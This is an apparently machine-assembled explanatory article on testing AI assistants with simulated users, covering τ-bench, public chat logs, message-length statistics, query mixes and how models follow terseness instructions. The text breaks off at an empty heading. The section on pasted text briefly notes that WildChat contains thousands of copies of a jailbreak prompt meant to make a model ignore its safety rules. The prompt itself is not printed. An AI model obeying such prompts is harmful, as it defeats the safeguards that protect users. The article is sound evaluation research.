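# Simulated terse users and query mixes in the testing of AI assistants

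## How simulated users are used to test assistants

A simulated user is a program that takes a person's place in tests of an interactive computer system. When the system is an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the simulated user is usually another AI model. A developer gives this model a description of a person and what they want, and the model writes messages that such a person might send. The assistant answers them, and the developer scores the answers. The score can change with the style of the messages, and developers often ask for short ones phrased as orders. It can also change with how many messages ask a question and how many request a piece of writing, which developers decide explicitly or by default.

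A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets it write. An assistant is a language model trained further to answer a user's messages. Many assistants can also search the web, run code or operate other software. The text a model receives is its prompt. Developers normally put standing instructions in a separate part of the prompt, called the system prompt, which the user does not see.

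A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an assistant. The quickest kind to make is a prompted simulator, a general-purpose assistant instructed to act as a user. A trained simulator is a model trained on messages that real users wrote, as in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). Either kind can work from a task intent, a description of what the simulated user wants. A prompted simulator is often also given a style instruction that describes how the user writes.

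In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) describe an ideal simulator as one that could reproduce anything a particular user might do on a particular task with a particular system. Developers use simulators that fall far short of this, largely because testing with real people is slow and expensive, and they would have to recruit and pay people again for each new version of the assistant. In *Announcing User Simulation in ADK Evaluation*, Google presents the simulator in its toolkit for building assistants as a way to test quickly on the developer's own machine. Simulators also avoid the privacy problems of using real conversations, which contain personal matters, and they can be used before a product's launch, when there may be no real conversations to use. For safety testing, Anthropic reports in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that it uses simulated users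 to put its models through long, hostile conversations, which spares people from having to do it.

Tests with simulated users are also repeatable, though only partly. A developer can give the same simulator the same task intent a hundred times, but the wording of the conversations will differ because language models usually choose words with some randomness.

### Two forms of test

In the simpler form, the simulator writes a whole batch of messages before the assistant receives any of them. The data company Databricks includes an example request for ten questions in its documentation. The request contains a description of the assistant, two kinds of user (a developer new to the platform and an experienced data scientist), two sample questions and the instruction that "Questions should be succinct, and human-like". In a similar Microsoft tool, the developer picks a task type such as "Simple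 Q&A" and a maximum number of samples.

Only the model that writes the messages receives the task intent. The assistant receives each message on its own and returns one answer, which a grader scores. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of grader: code, which can check for a matching phrase or number; another language model, which applies written criteria; and people. For a factual question, the grader can compare the answer with a reference answer, which the Databricks and Microsoft tools both generate along with the question. An email or a story has no single right version, so a model or a person generally has to judge it.

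In a batch, the developer often describes the simulated users only in general terms, and the simulator makes up what each one wants as it goes. If it writes only "fix this", there may be no record of what the user wanted fixed, so the grader has to guess, just as the assistant does.

The other form of test is a conversation. A list of messages written in advance doesn't work once the assistant can ask questions. Google points out that an assistant that needs two values to perform a task may ask for them one at a time or both at once. So the developer supplies an opening message and a plan, and the simulator writes the rest in response to the assistant. Google's *User Simulation* gives the example of a user who wants the assistant to roll a 20-sided die and then check whether the result is a prime number. The plan is the task intent, and only the simulator receives it. Google Cloud's *Simulate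 agent behavior* calls it a hidden instruction. After each reply from the assistant, the simulator reads the conversation so far and writes the next message, until it signals that it has finished or the conversation reaches a limit.

Developers can score a simulated conversation at more than one level. The software described in MLflow's *Conversation Simulation* can, for example, grade each reply for safety and the whole conversation for completeness. If the assistant can take actions, developers can also set aside what it said and check the result. In Anthropic's example, an assistant may say it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

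### τ-bench

The best-known test of this conversational kind is τ-bench (for "Tool-Agent-User"), which the customer-service company Sierra released in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) uses two imaginary businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The system under test is an agent, an assistant that can act through software tools. It receives the company's rules, along with tools for looking up and changing records. The simulated customer, originally played by GPT-4, receives an instruction that the agent never sees.

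In one retail task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction ends with "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." The shop's rules allow one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the correct result is to return only the bottle. When the simulator sends a stop signal, a program compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. This scoring is quick and objective, but an agent that returned the bottle without first asking for confirmation would break the shop's rules and still score 1.

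This scoring works only if each task has exactly one right ending. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each draft instruction, read the conversations and rewrote the instruction until they found no more ambiguity, running every retail task more than 40 times. Mei Davis is brief, but the instruction settles every preference that affects the result, and the agent can ask for missing details. When a terse message is part of a batch, the assistant can't get missing details by asking.

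Because conversations vary from run to run, Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n; the benchmark score is the average over tasks. GPT-4o, the best agent in the original experiments, solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. By March 2026, text agents that reason before replying had reached about 85%, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*. Sierra released two successors to the benchmark, in June 2025 and March 2026, and the newer one corrects tasks in which outside auditors had found ambiguities and wrong expected actions.

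The simulated customer cost about 23 cents per retail task, against 38 cents for the agent, and mostly did as instructed. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of running the simulator and attributed 2% to 4% of the failures to the simulator. This checked only whether the simulator followed its instructions, which it can do perfectly without writing like a real customer. On τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that changing only the simulator shifted an agent's score by up to 23.7 points. Researchers can test the simulator's realism by replacing it with people and keeping everything else the same, as in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026).

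### Earlier simulators and human prompt writers

User simulation is older than today's language models. In the late 1990s, researchers were building telephone systems that booked flights by voice, and they wanted these systems to learn by trial and error when to ask a question and when to confirm an answer. Testing a handful of designs on real callers took many subjects and a long time. Recorded dialogues covered too few cases to replace live callers. In *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) put the typical collection at around a thousand annotated dialogues, while even a trivial system could have more than 100,000 combinations of situation and action.

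Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical user simulator in 1997. It chose the user's next action from probabilities that depended only on the system's last action, P(user action | last system action), which researchers could estimate from recorded dialogues. The simulator had no memory and no goal, so a simulated traveller could ask for a flight from New York and then give New York as the destination. Later designs gave the simulated user a fixed goal in the form of a table (departure city, destination, date). The task intent now serves the same purpose.

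Most of these simulators produced abstract moves, such as "provide destination", instead of sentences, to avoid reproducing the variety of human language. Whether a simulated user should be terse or chatty therefore hardly came up. Schatzmann and colleagues did, however, want a simulator to represent the statistical distribution over all types of user behaviour. They favoured learning this distribution from data because designers' common sense about users was a poor guide. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues also observed that researchers rarely took the strategies their systems had learned from simulated users and tested them on real ones.

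Developers of modern assistants needed large numbers of written requests, at first mainly for training, and turned to people to write them. Some developers paid contractors. OpenAssistant, an open project to build a public collection of conversations, relied on more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote most of its 161,443 messages. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reprints the volunteers' guidelines. Volunteers writing as users were to vary the phrasing, politeness and amount of context, and to mix straightforward questions with questions that have no clear answer. They were to leave no typos and submit no prompt "without a clear request", and reviewers could flag prompts that lacked one.

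These instructions covered both style and mix, and they predate the use of models to write messages. If every volunteer had followed them, the collection would contain no misspelt or unclear messages, however real users write.

### Style and mix in a single prompt

The following simulator prompt is invented, but it puts together the kinds of instruction described above.

> You use a general-purpose AI assistant. Write 100 messages that you might send to it. Keep each message under ten words and phrase it as a command, with no greeting, thanks or background. In 70 messages, ask for information or an explanation. In the other 30, ask for something new, such as an email, a story or code.

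The prompt for simulating terse users has two independent settings. The style instruction requires each message to be a command of under ten words with no background. The query mix sets the ratio across the whole set at 70 question-answering requests to 30 content-generation requests. A model might respond with "explain compound interest" and "write email to landlord". The word "question" tends to obscure the settings' independence, because a question-answering request can be phrased as a command, as "explain compound interest" is.

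A reader can judge from a single message whether a person would write it, but judging whether a 70 to 30 query mix is realistic requires a count of what real users ask for. A developer without such a count is guessing. A style instruction that bans background may also remove facts the assistant needs, along with the pleasantries.

Tools for simulating conversations usually have a labelled setting for the user's style. Google and MLflow both separate the user's goal from the user's persona, and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, shows a simulated user with settings for expertise, tone and patience. *Simulated-User Personas & Multi-Turn Evaluation*, the manual for the data-labelling tool Potato, lists a ready-made "terse" persona, described as "One-line replies, gives only what's asked". The query mix is easier to overlook. It often results simply from which scenarios the developer happened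 to write, and in τ-bench it follows from the list of tasks.

### Content validity and concurrent validity

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of validity in tests that use simulated users. Content validity is the degree to which the simulated messages resemble the use they are meant to represent. Researchers check it by comparing the length, wording, purpose and other features of simulated and real messages. Concurrent validity is the degree to which the test's results agree with results from real users. Researchers check it by testing the same assistants with both simulated and real users and comparing the scores or rankings. Liu and colleagues complain that researchers have mostly checked only concurrent validity. Their own comparison of simulated and real conversations suggests that simulated users are easier to deal with than real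 ones.

A test's content validity doesn't determine whether it ranks assistants correctly. If unnaturally curt messages lowered every assistant's score by ten points, the messages would have poor content validity and the scores would be too low, but the ranking would still match the one from real users. Conversely, a test with lifelike messages would rank assistants incorrectly if its grader rewarded long answers that real users dislike.

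Both kinds of validity depend on whom the messages are meant to represent and what the test is for. Databricks advises that a test set should reflect the range of requests the application will meet. Ten succinct questions from data engineers may represent the users of a technical help system fairly well, but they would be useless as a sample of what the public asks a general assistant. A developer needs realistic messages in realistic proportions to estimate how often an assistant satisfies its users, but may do better with a deliberately unbalanced set when looking for failures. Potato offers its terse and impatient personas on the grounds that default simulated users are too cooperative and make assistants look better than they are. The invented prompt above specifies neither a population nor a purpose, so a score from its 100 messages could not yet be called valid or invalid.

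## What real users ask for and how they phrase it

Researchers have published millions of messages that people sent to AI assistants, and OpenAI and Microsoft have released counts of what their users ask for. Developers can use these sources to set the style instruction and the query mix in a simulator's prompt. The sources disagree a great deal, because they cover different people, count different things and date from different years.

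### Three public logs

Much of the research on how people write to assistants relies on WildChat, a log of about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. Zhao, Ren and colleagues describe in *WildChat* (2024) how they collected it by running two free chatbots, one powered by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4, from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models. Visitors did not need an account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. Only 53% of the exchanges are in English.

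The people who used GPT-4 for free on a programmers' website were probably not typical users. Zhao and colleagues think that most had some connection to IT, and that anonymity may have drawn people with requests they would avoid making on a service that required registration. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10% of user messages as toxic.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later, larger release of WildChat with conversations from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Among people who used Copilot on no more than ten days, 3.5% of conversations were creative writing and 5.1% were programming. Among WildChat users with equally little activity, the figures were 21.6% and 14.5%. Overall, WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its casual ones. The later release also contains huge numbers of messages that follow identical templates,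 for tasks such as translation, and seem to come from programs rather than people. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is another collection of a million conversations, recorded from April to August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or send the same message to two models side by side. Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an early open model that few people would choose today. Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying the latest models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions. A person testing a model may ask a riddle whose answer they already know, which is little evidence of what they would ask if they needed help. Some groups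 of near-identical messages probably came from scripts.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is much newer and covers only programming. It collects developers' sessions with coding agents, which are assistants that can read and change the files of a software project. The developers had installed a tool called Entire, which saves each transcript alongside the code, and had published both on the code-sharing site GitHub. By September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts.

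These developers are early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes Entire. The log contains no private company code. It also lacks some of the failures, because a transcript never reaches it if the developer throws away everything the agent did, so it probably omits many of the messages people wrote just before they gave up.

Researchers can avoid some of this self-selection by recruiting people. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) hired 1,058 participants through Prolific, a site for study volunteers, and let them choose their own tasks. Half of the conversations had at least eight messages, counting both sides, whereas the median in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M was two, one message and its reply. But participants had ten minutes for each task and had to note their thoughts as they went, so they may have kept talking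 for longer than they normally would.

### Message length

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hundred tokens of English come to about 75 words.

Real users write fairly long messages on average. Zhao and colleagues report a mean of 296 tokens per user message in WildChat and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. But the standard deviation in WildChat is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the mean. Since no message can have fewer than zero tokens, a spread this wide has to come from a small number of very long messages.

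Suppose 99 users each write 15 words and one pastes in a 3,000-word contract. The mean is about 45 words and the median is 15. A simulator set to write 45 words would match the mean, but no user in the group writes messages of that length.

The median and the upper percentiles are more useful. *CASTILLO* (2025) gives them for ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Half of the prompts had at most about 65 tokens and 95% had at most 1,400, but the longest had 161,306, about the length of a long novel. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a median of 19 words and a mean of 25.8 in a live customer-service product. The two are close, perhaps because customers seldom have a document to paste. In a separate sample of 226 items from the same traffic, 86% had 50 words or fewer and none reached 200.

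The invented prompt in the previous section limited every message to fewer than ten words, but messages that short are not typical in either the live product or ShareGPT. At least half of the customers in the live product wrote 19 words or more. Half of the ShareGPT prompts exceeded roughly 50 words, though people may be more likely to share conversations they put some effort into.

A length limit for simulated users also removes the variation in length found in real requests. The requests in Alpaca, which a language model wrote for training other models, have a mean length of 20 tokens and a standard deviation of 15. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations, the standard deviation is 143 tokens, about twice the mean. A simulator that follows one style instruction for a whole batch is likely to produce a spread closer to Alpaca's, whatever length the developer picks.

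Hicke and Tomlinson found that average sentence length, their measure of complexity, rose by about half among Copilot users in six months of 2024. Individual users' averages changed by only 6% to 10%. Most of the rise came from new users who wrote longer sentences from the start.

### Pasted text

Many of the longest messages contain pasted text, such as essays to correct, code to fix and error reports to explain. Some users paste whole prompts that they found online. In WildChat, 211 users sent a total of 3,903 copies of one prompt, a text of more than 300 words designed to make the model ignore its safety rules.

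Coding logs also contain text that software adds to what the user types. Before sorting the prompts in SWE-chat by topic, Baumann and colleagues had to remove code blocks, notices that the user had interrupted the agent, and messages that other programs had inserted.

If a user types "fix grammar" above a pasted 800-word essay, the log shows a message of 802 words, though the user typed only two. A simulator with a ten-word limit can reproduce the instruction but has to leave out the essay, so the assistant has nothing to correct. It would be more realistic to set two lengths, one for what the user types and one for what the user pastes. The mean lengths published by Zhao and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues combine the two, so a developer who wants separate figures has to calculate them from the messages.

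Analyses of topics can also leave out the shortest messages. Zheng and colleagues removed prompts with fewer than 32 characters, along with very long ones. Baumann and colleagues set the lower limit at 30, after removing code. "Write email to landlord" has 23 characters and "explain compound interest" has 25, so both analyses would have excluded them.

### Commands, questions and fragments

Phrasing is much less well documented than length. Zhao et al. and Zheng et al. report languages, topics and harmful content, but they do not break messages down into commands, questions and keyword fragments, or count typos or uses of "please". A developer who wants a simulator to write 60% of its messages as commands would have to sample one of the logs and count.

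The logs at least show that all these forms occur. One WildChat user's entire message was "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". It has a missing apostrophe and a grammatical slip, and it is neither a question nor an order. The user might want a price, a list of things to check or instructions for starting the engine. Other people type a bare topic, as they would into a search engine. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) gives "chimney cake" as an example.

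Developers who copy sample messages from research papers may get too tidy a picture of how people write. Shelby and colleagues corrected the grammar and spelling of the user messages they quote, which makes sense in a paper about what people want. A simulator that imitated those examples would produce messages with fewer errors than the originals.

Politeness is hard to count because it often appears in the same message as a request, as when a user types "hello" or "please" while asking for help with code. Some people send only a greeting and wait. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model judge whether users had completed their tasks, and many of the WildChat conversations it marked as incomplete had no task, only a message such as "Hi". Telling a simulated user to omit greetings would eliminate these openings.

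Individual users are also fairly consistent. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines how people in WildChat word their requests. According to Hicke and Tomlinson's summary of the results, wording is largely habitual, and the habits form within a user's first three to five conversations. If a simulator picks a new style for each message, the batch may have the right mix of curt and chatty messages but no believable individual users. Assigning a style to each simulated user would be better.

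Most user messages in longer conversations are follow-ups. In ThoughtTrace, only 25% of user messages were first requests, and 57% extended or built on an earlier task. In SWE-chat's sessions with the agent Claude Code, about 46% of user prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. Follow-ups can be very short and still be clear, as when a user writes "Shorter" after the assistant has drafted a letter. A developer who bases the length of standalone test openings on all user messages will probably make them too short.

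### Where information ends and content begins

Building a query mix requires a rule for classifying requests. TUNA, a taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to describe what people ask assistants to do. They read 1,193 conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT and sorted the requests into 57 types, then grouped the types into 14 strategies and the strategies into six broad modes.

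The mode at one end of the scale is information seeking, in which the user wants something that already exists, such as the population of Tokyo or a list of games similar to Minecraft. The mode at the other end is content creation and transformation, in which the user wants a new or altered piece of work, such as a poem, email, program or translation.

Two other modes lie between them. Information processing covers explanations, summaries and comparisons, while procedural guidance and execution covers instructions, calculations and repairs. The remaining two modes concern the conversation more than the task. One covers greetings, small talk and clarification, and the other covers directions to the assistant, such as "use bullet points".

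Calculating a ratio of questions to content requests requires deciding how to classify borderline requests. Explanations and requests such as "How do I tie a tie?" count as question-answering requests here, although TUNA classes explanations as information processing. Summaries are harder to classify because they could count as either questions or content requests. TUNA treats a summary as a way of processing information, but the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, an account of OpenAI's research, lists "Summarize this long article" as an example of writing.

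Editing causes a similar problem. TUNA groups it with content creation, although the user has already written the text and may only want the commas fixed.

The grammatical form of a message does not settle any of this. Commands, questions and fragments can each ask for information or for content:

| Form | Asks for information | Asks for new content |
|---|---|---|
| Command | list capitals of europe | write email to landlord |
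| Question | What is the population of Tokyo? | can you write my cover letter? |
| Keyword fragment | buttermilk pancakes | cover letter barista no experience |

The grammatical form of a request doesn't always show its type. "List capitals of europe" is an order to produce a list, but a correct list from an atlas would serve equally well, so it is a question-answering request. "Can you write my cover letter?" is literally a question about the assistant's abilities. It counts as a content-generation request because the user wants a letter that doesn't exist yet.

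Simple rules based on wording therefore fail. Counting question marks would misclassify both examples. Treating "can you" as the start of a content request would misclassify "Can you access the internet?", which TUNA classes as a genuine question about the system.

A better test is what the user will do with the reply. A message is a question-answering request if the user needs to know something, and a request for content if they will send, run, publish or hand in the result. Chatterji and colleagues, whose study of ChatGPT appears below, similarly separate out requests for output that can go straight into a production process, such as a written passage or a few lines of code.

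Some messages are still ambiguous. Another WildChat user asked the chatbot to "make a ceer model paragraph" on why it is important to preserve Africa's rainforest. The second half is a question, but the user apparently needed a paragraph in a set format, probably for school, which makes it a content request. "Show me data analysis with pandas", an example from Shelby and colleagues, is harder to classify. Pandas is a software library for working with data, and the user could want code to run, instructions to follow or just an illustration. Shelby and colleagues point out that later messages may clear this up, though not always, but a batch of isolated messages has no later messages to check.

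A single message can also contain two requests. When Shelby and colleagues tested TUNA on 1,247 further user messages, they allowed more than one label for each, which isn't possible with a ratio that has to add up to 100%.

### What people use ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) analyzes a sample of messages from OpenAI's consumer service, 1.58 million messages from 1.1 million conversations according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Automatic classifiers sorted the messages by purpose. OpenAI defines "asking" messages as those that seek information or advice. In a "doing" message, the user wants ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task, and in an "expressing" message, the user shares views or feelings without wanting either.

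UNU reports an overall split of 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. A simulator prompt that allows only questions and content requests excludes expressing. Without that group, the ratio of asking to doing is 55 to 45.

The Doing category is also broader than content generation because it includes tasks performed on material the user already has. UNU reports that about two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise modify text the user supplied. Writing made up 28% of the sample, so roughly 19% of all messages were requests of this kind. The invented prompt is only a request for new material, so it leaves out one of the most common uses of ChatGPT.

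Among work-related messages, the share classed as "doing" rises to 56%. These messages come from people who used ChatGPT for their jobs through consumer accounts rather than a company subscription. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something.

OpenAI's other 2026 publications have the same restriction. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) counts messages on consumer plans and leaves out the enterprise and education products and Codex, the company's coding agent. It acknowledges that this understates use at work and in education. OpenAI's newest figures, which cover messages from September 2026, also exclude Codex and enterprise accounts. If enterprise and Codex users mostly hand over tasks, as seems likely, the share of doing across all OpenAI's products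 is higher than in the consumer data.

The shares of asking and doing also change over time. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that later in the period studied by Chatterji and colleagues, asking had reached 52% and doing had fallen to 35%, a ratio of about 60 to 40.

### Other products, other ratios

Hicke and Tomlinson provide the closest equivalent for Microsoft. They sampled about a thousand Copilot conversations a day from April to September 2024 and had a language model assign each conversation one of nine purposes. Two of these, simple factual lookup and more involved information gathering, correspond roughly to asking, and text generation is the nearest match for content requests.

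The table below compares these results with figures from ChatGPT, WildChat and SWE-chat. The rows do not add up to 100% because each study has other categories that are not shown. The categories shown only roughly correspond across studies.

| Source | Unit | Users and period | Information | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNU, on Chatterji and colleagues | messages | ChatGPT consumer plans, 2024–25 | 49% | 40% |
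| Campaign Asia, on the same study | messages | the same, at a later date | 52% | 35% |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | conversations | Bing Copilot, April 2024 | 75% | 6% |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | conversations | Bing Copilot, September 2024 | 68% | 12% |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | conversations | WildChat, early 2023 | 55% | 23% |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | conversations | WildChat, August 2024 | 28% | 55% |
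| Baumann and colleagues | prompts | coding agents, 2026 | 18% (understanding code) | 12% (new code) |

Copilot grew out of a search engine, and in April 2024 about 5% of its conversations were still attempts to reach a particular website. In WildChat, requests for information outnumbered requests for text by more than two to one at the start, but by the end there were only half as many requests for information as for text. Some of this change may reflect which users kept coming back. *WildVis* (2024), which maps the topics in both large chat logs, finds a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations in which people asked for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. A group of enthusiasts like this can shift the mix of requests to a free service even if what the public wants hasn't changed.

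Programmers' most common specific request in SWE-chat was for help understanding existing code. Another 32% of prompts fell into an "other" category. The classifier received each prompt without the surrounding conversation, and some prompts made no sense on their own.

Anthropic's Economic Index mainly classifies conversations with Claude by occupational task, such as debugging software or preparing lessons. A teacher preparing a lesson may ask for facts or for a worksheet, so these categories can't be converted into a ratio of questions to content requests.

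Estimates of what users ask for depend on the classifier, even for a single log. Zhao and colleagues classified the opening messages of 1,000 WildChat conversations and found that 6% asked for factual information and 62% for help with writing or for creative work. Hicke and Tomlinson, who used different categories and classified whole conversations, put factual lookup at 32% early in the same log and 17% later. Automatic labels are also only moderately reliable. Hicke and Tomlinson adapted their instructions for labelling a conversation's purpose from earlier work in which GPT-4's agreement with human judges scored 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

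Counting messages instead of conversations can reverse the ratio of questions to writing requests. In a hypothetical sample of ten conversations, seven consist of a single question. In each of the other three, the user requests a piece of writing and then sends five messages asking for changes. Questions make up 70% of the conversations but only 28% of the messages (7 of 25).

The size of this effect depends on the product. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of one exchange per conversation on Perplexity, an AI search service, and three on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The means are 1.6 for Perplexity and 7.5 for ChatGPT. Whether a developer counts messages or conversations therefore makes little difference for Perplexity but could make a large one for ChatGPT, and OpenAI's published shares are all by message.

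A batch of simulated messages consists entirely of openings, so its query mix is best based on a count of real users' opening messages. A test made up of whole conversations needs a count by conversation. The ChatGPT shares don't exactly fit either case because they include every follow-up message.

The invented prompt's ratio of 70 to 30 falls within the range found among real users, but so does 40 to 60. The ratio of information requests to content requests is between 55 to 45 and 60 to 40 for ChatGPT's consumer users, about 85 to 15 for Copilot's users in September 2024, and about 34 to 66 for WildChat's in August 2024.

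## What happens when a prompt tells a model to write like a terse user

The invented prompt defines a terse user through a word limit and a few rules. Other simulator prompts use sample messages, a description of a particular person, or adjectives such as "curt", and many combine several of these. Models tend to miss the intended style by either keeping the messages polished and wordy or exaggerating a trait until the messages no longer resemble anything a real user would write.

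### What models write without a style instruction

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) recorded 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on a maths problem or a document such as an email. They then had GPT-4o play the same users on the same tasks, with varying amounts of information about how each person wrote. The table gives the average number of words per user message.

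| Style information in GPT-4o's prompt | Maths | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| Writing habits, such as grammar and spelling | 51.4 | 83.4 |
| Interaction habits, such as message length and feedback | 23.5 | 41.7 |
| A range of message lengths only | 21.4 | 30.5 |
| Full profile and a range of lengths | 18.5 | 28.8 |
| Real users, for comparison | 15.5 | 32.6 |

When given no style information, GPT-4o wrote almost six times as much per message as people did in the maths conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* reports a similar gap for the customer-service product, whose real users wrote a median of 19 words and whose simulated customers wrote a median of 111.

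The usual explanation is that developers train these models to be thorough, cooperative assistants, and the training carries over when a model plays someone else. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency inside a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The researchers had Qwen reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for each point of view and subtracted the assistant average from the user average. Adding this difference to the activations while the model wrote pushed it towards the user's role, and subtracting it pushed the model towards the assistant's.

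Researchers tested pushes towards the user's side and the assistant's side on simple requests, without telling Qwen to act as a user. With no push, Qwen asked for help with flat-pack furniture in one long sentence that covered the manual, the parts, the tools and the need for a secure result. A push towards the user's side produced "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture" and one more short sentence. A push towards the assistant's side produced a paragraph of assembly instructions. Resemblance to real users, rated on a five-point scale, averaged 1.5 with no push, 3.8 with the strongest push towards the user and about 1 with the opposite push.

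The fault is common enough that *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) has its automatic judge deduct marks for "over-polishing terse users".

### Adjectives

An adjective such as "brief" doesn't specify a length. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports how often seven models followed general writing instructions. All seven followed "keep sentences short" more than 99% of the time, but compliance with "keep body short" ranged from 57% for Mixtral to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B. A text made of short sentences can still be long, and one that counts as short in such a test could be very long for a chat message.

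Some instructions describe something other than how the user writes. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, told their simplest simulator to "avoid being too detailed". A model could follow this instruction by leaving out facts the assistant needs while still writing full, courteous sentences. Another simulator received a randomly chosen persona, such as "Be Impatient: Expect fast, to-the-point answers". This describes the replies the user wants, but an impatient person may well write a long complaint.

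Personas did help somewhat in this experiment. Suh and colleagues used each simulator to train an assistant, then compared it with the original assistant on tasks from real users. The trained assistant's win rate was 55% with the simplest simulator and 61% with personas. But it was almost as high, at 60%, with a simulator that began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and it reached 68% with a trained simulator.

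### Word limits

A prompt can define "brief" with a word range. Dou and colleagues took the lengths of the shortest and longest messages in each person's real conversation, widened that range slightly and put it in the prompt. For someone whose messages had 3 to 43 words, the range was 1 to 45. As the table shows, this alone brought the average message length for documents to within about two words of the real average.

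The simulated messages resembled real ones mostly in length. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the similarity of writing style in the document messages at 2.73 out of 5 without the range and 2.81 with it. The simulator also spread its demands over more messages. It took 11.9 turns to finish a document, against 6.9 for real users, so its shorter messages still added up to more text than people wrote. The conditions were also favourable, because each range came from the conversation the model was imitating, which a developer testing a new product would not have.

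Models also count imperfectly. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when given a single instruction, wrote the required number of sentences 73% of the time and met character limits 81% of the time. *LIFEBench* (2025) finds that models follow length instructions unreliably, especially for long texts, so miscounting is less of a problem for terse messages, where the loss of natural variation in length matters more.

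Two recent prompts combine a length with other rules. The one in *DyadMem* (2026) sets most messages at 8 to 20 words and a minority at 25 to 45, and adds that length "must ebb and flow". This should give more variety than a single limit, but whoever writes the prompt still has to guess the proportion of short to long messages.

The other prompt, from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), is for simulating users with delusions or in distress. It requires two to four short sentences, each with closing punctuation. A simulator that followed it could not produce the WildChat message about "buying a car from a junkyard", which has no final punctuation and isn't a full sentence.

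### Prohibitions

Models are fairly good at leaving things out when told to. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o avoided forbidden keywords in 95% of the tests and never used a comma when told not to. *"Don't Say It!"* (2026) tests models on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain other words. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, avoided the banned words 98.5% of the time when it had the list in advance, compared with 34% without it.

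*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a more discouraging result: models often produce the exact word they were told to avoid, and naming the word can make it more likely to appear. But it tests words that the context strongly calls for, such as "Paris" in answer to a question about the capital of France. A request to an assistant rarely calls for a greeting that strongly, so "no greeting" is probably one of the easier rules to follow.

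A ban removes only the features it lists. A ban on greetings and thanks would still allow "I would appreciate assistance in composing an email to my landlord", which is not terse. A ban can also exclude ways real people write. The *DyadMem* prompt bans "telegram-style fragments" except in very short replies, so it rules out requests such as "buttermilk pancakes".

Developers can ban each new fault they notice, but a model may not follow every rule in a long list. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. With 80 rules or more, almost no essay followed them all.

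### Sample messages and descriptions of a person

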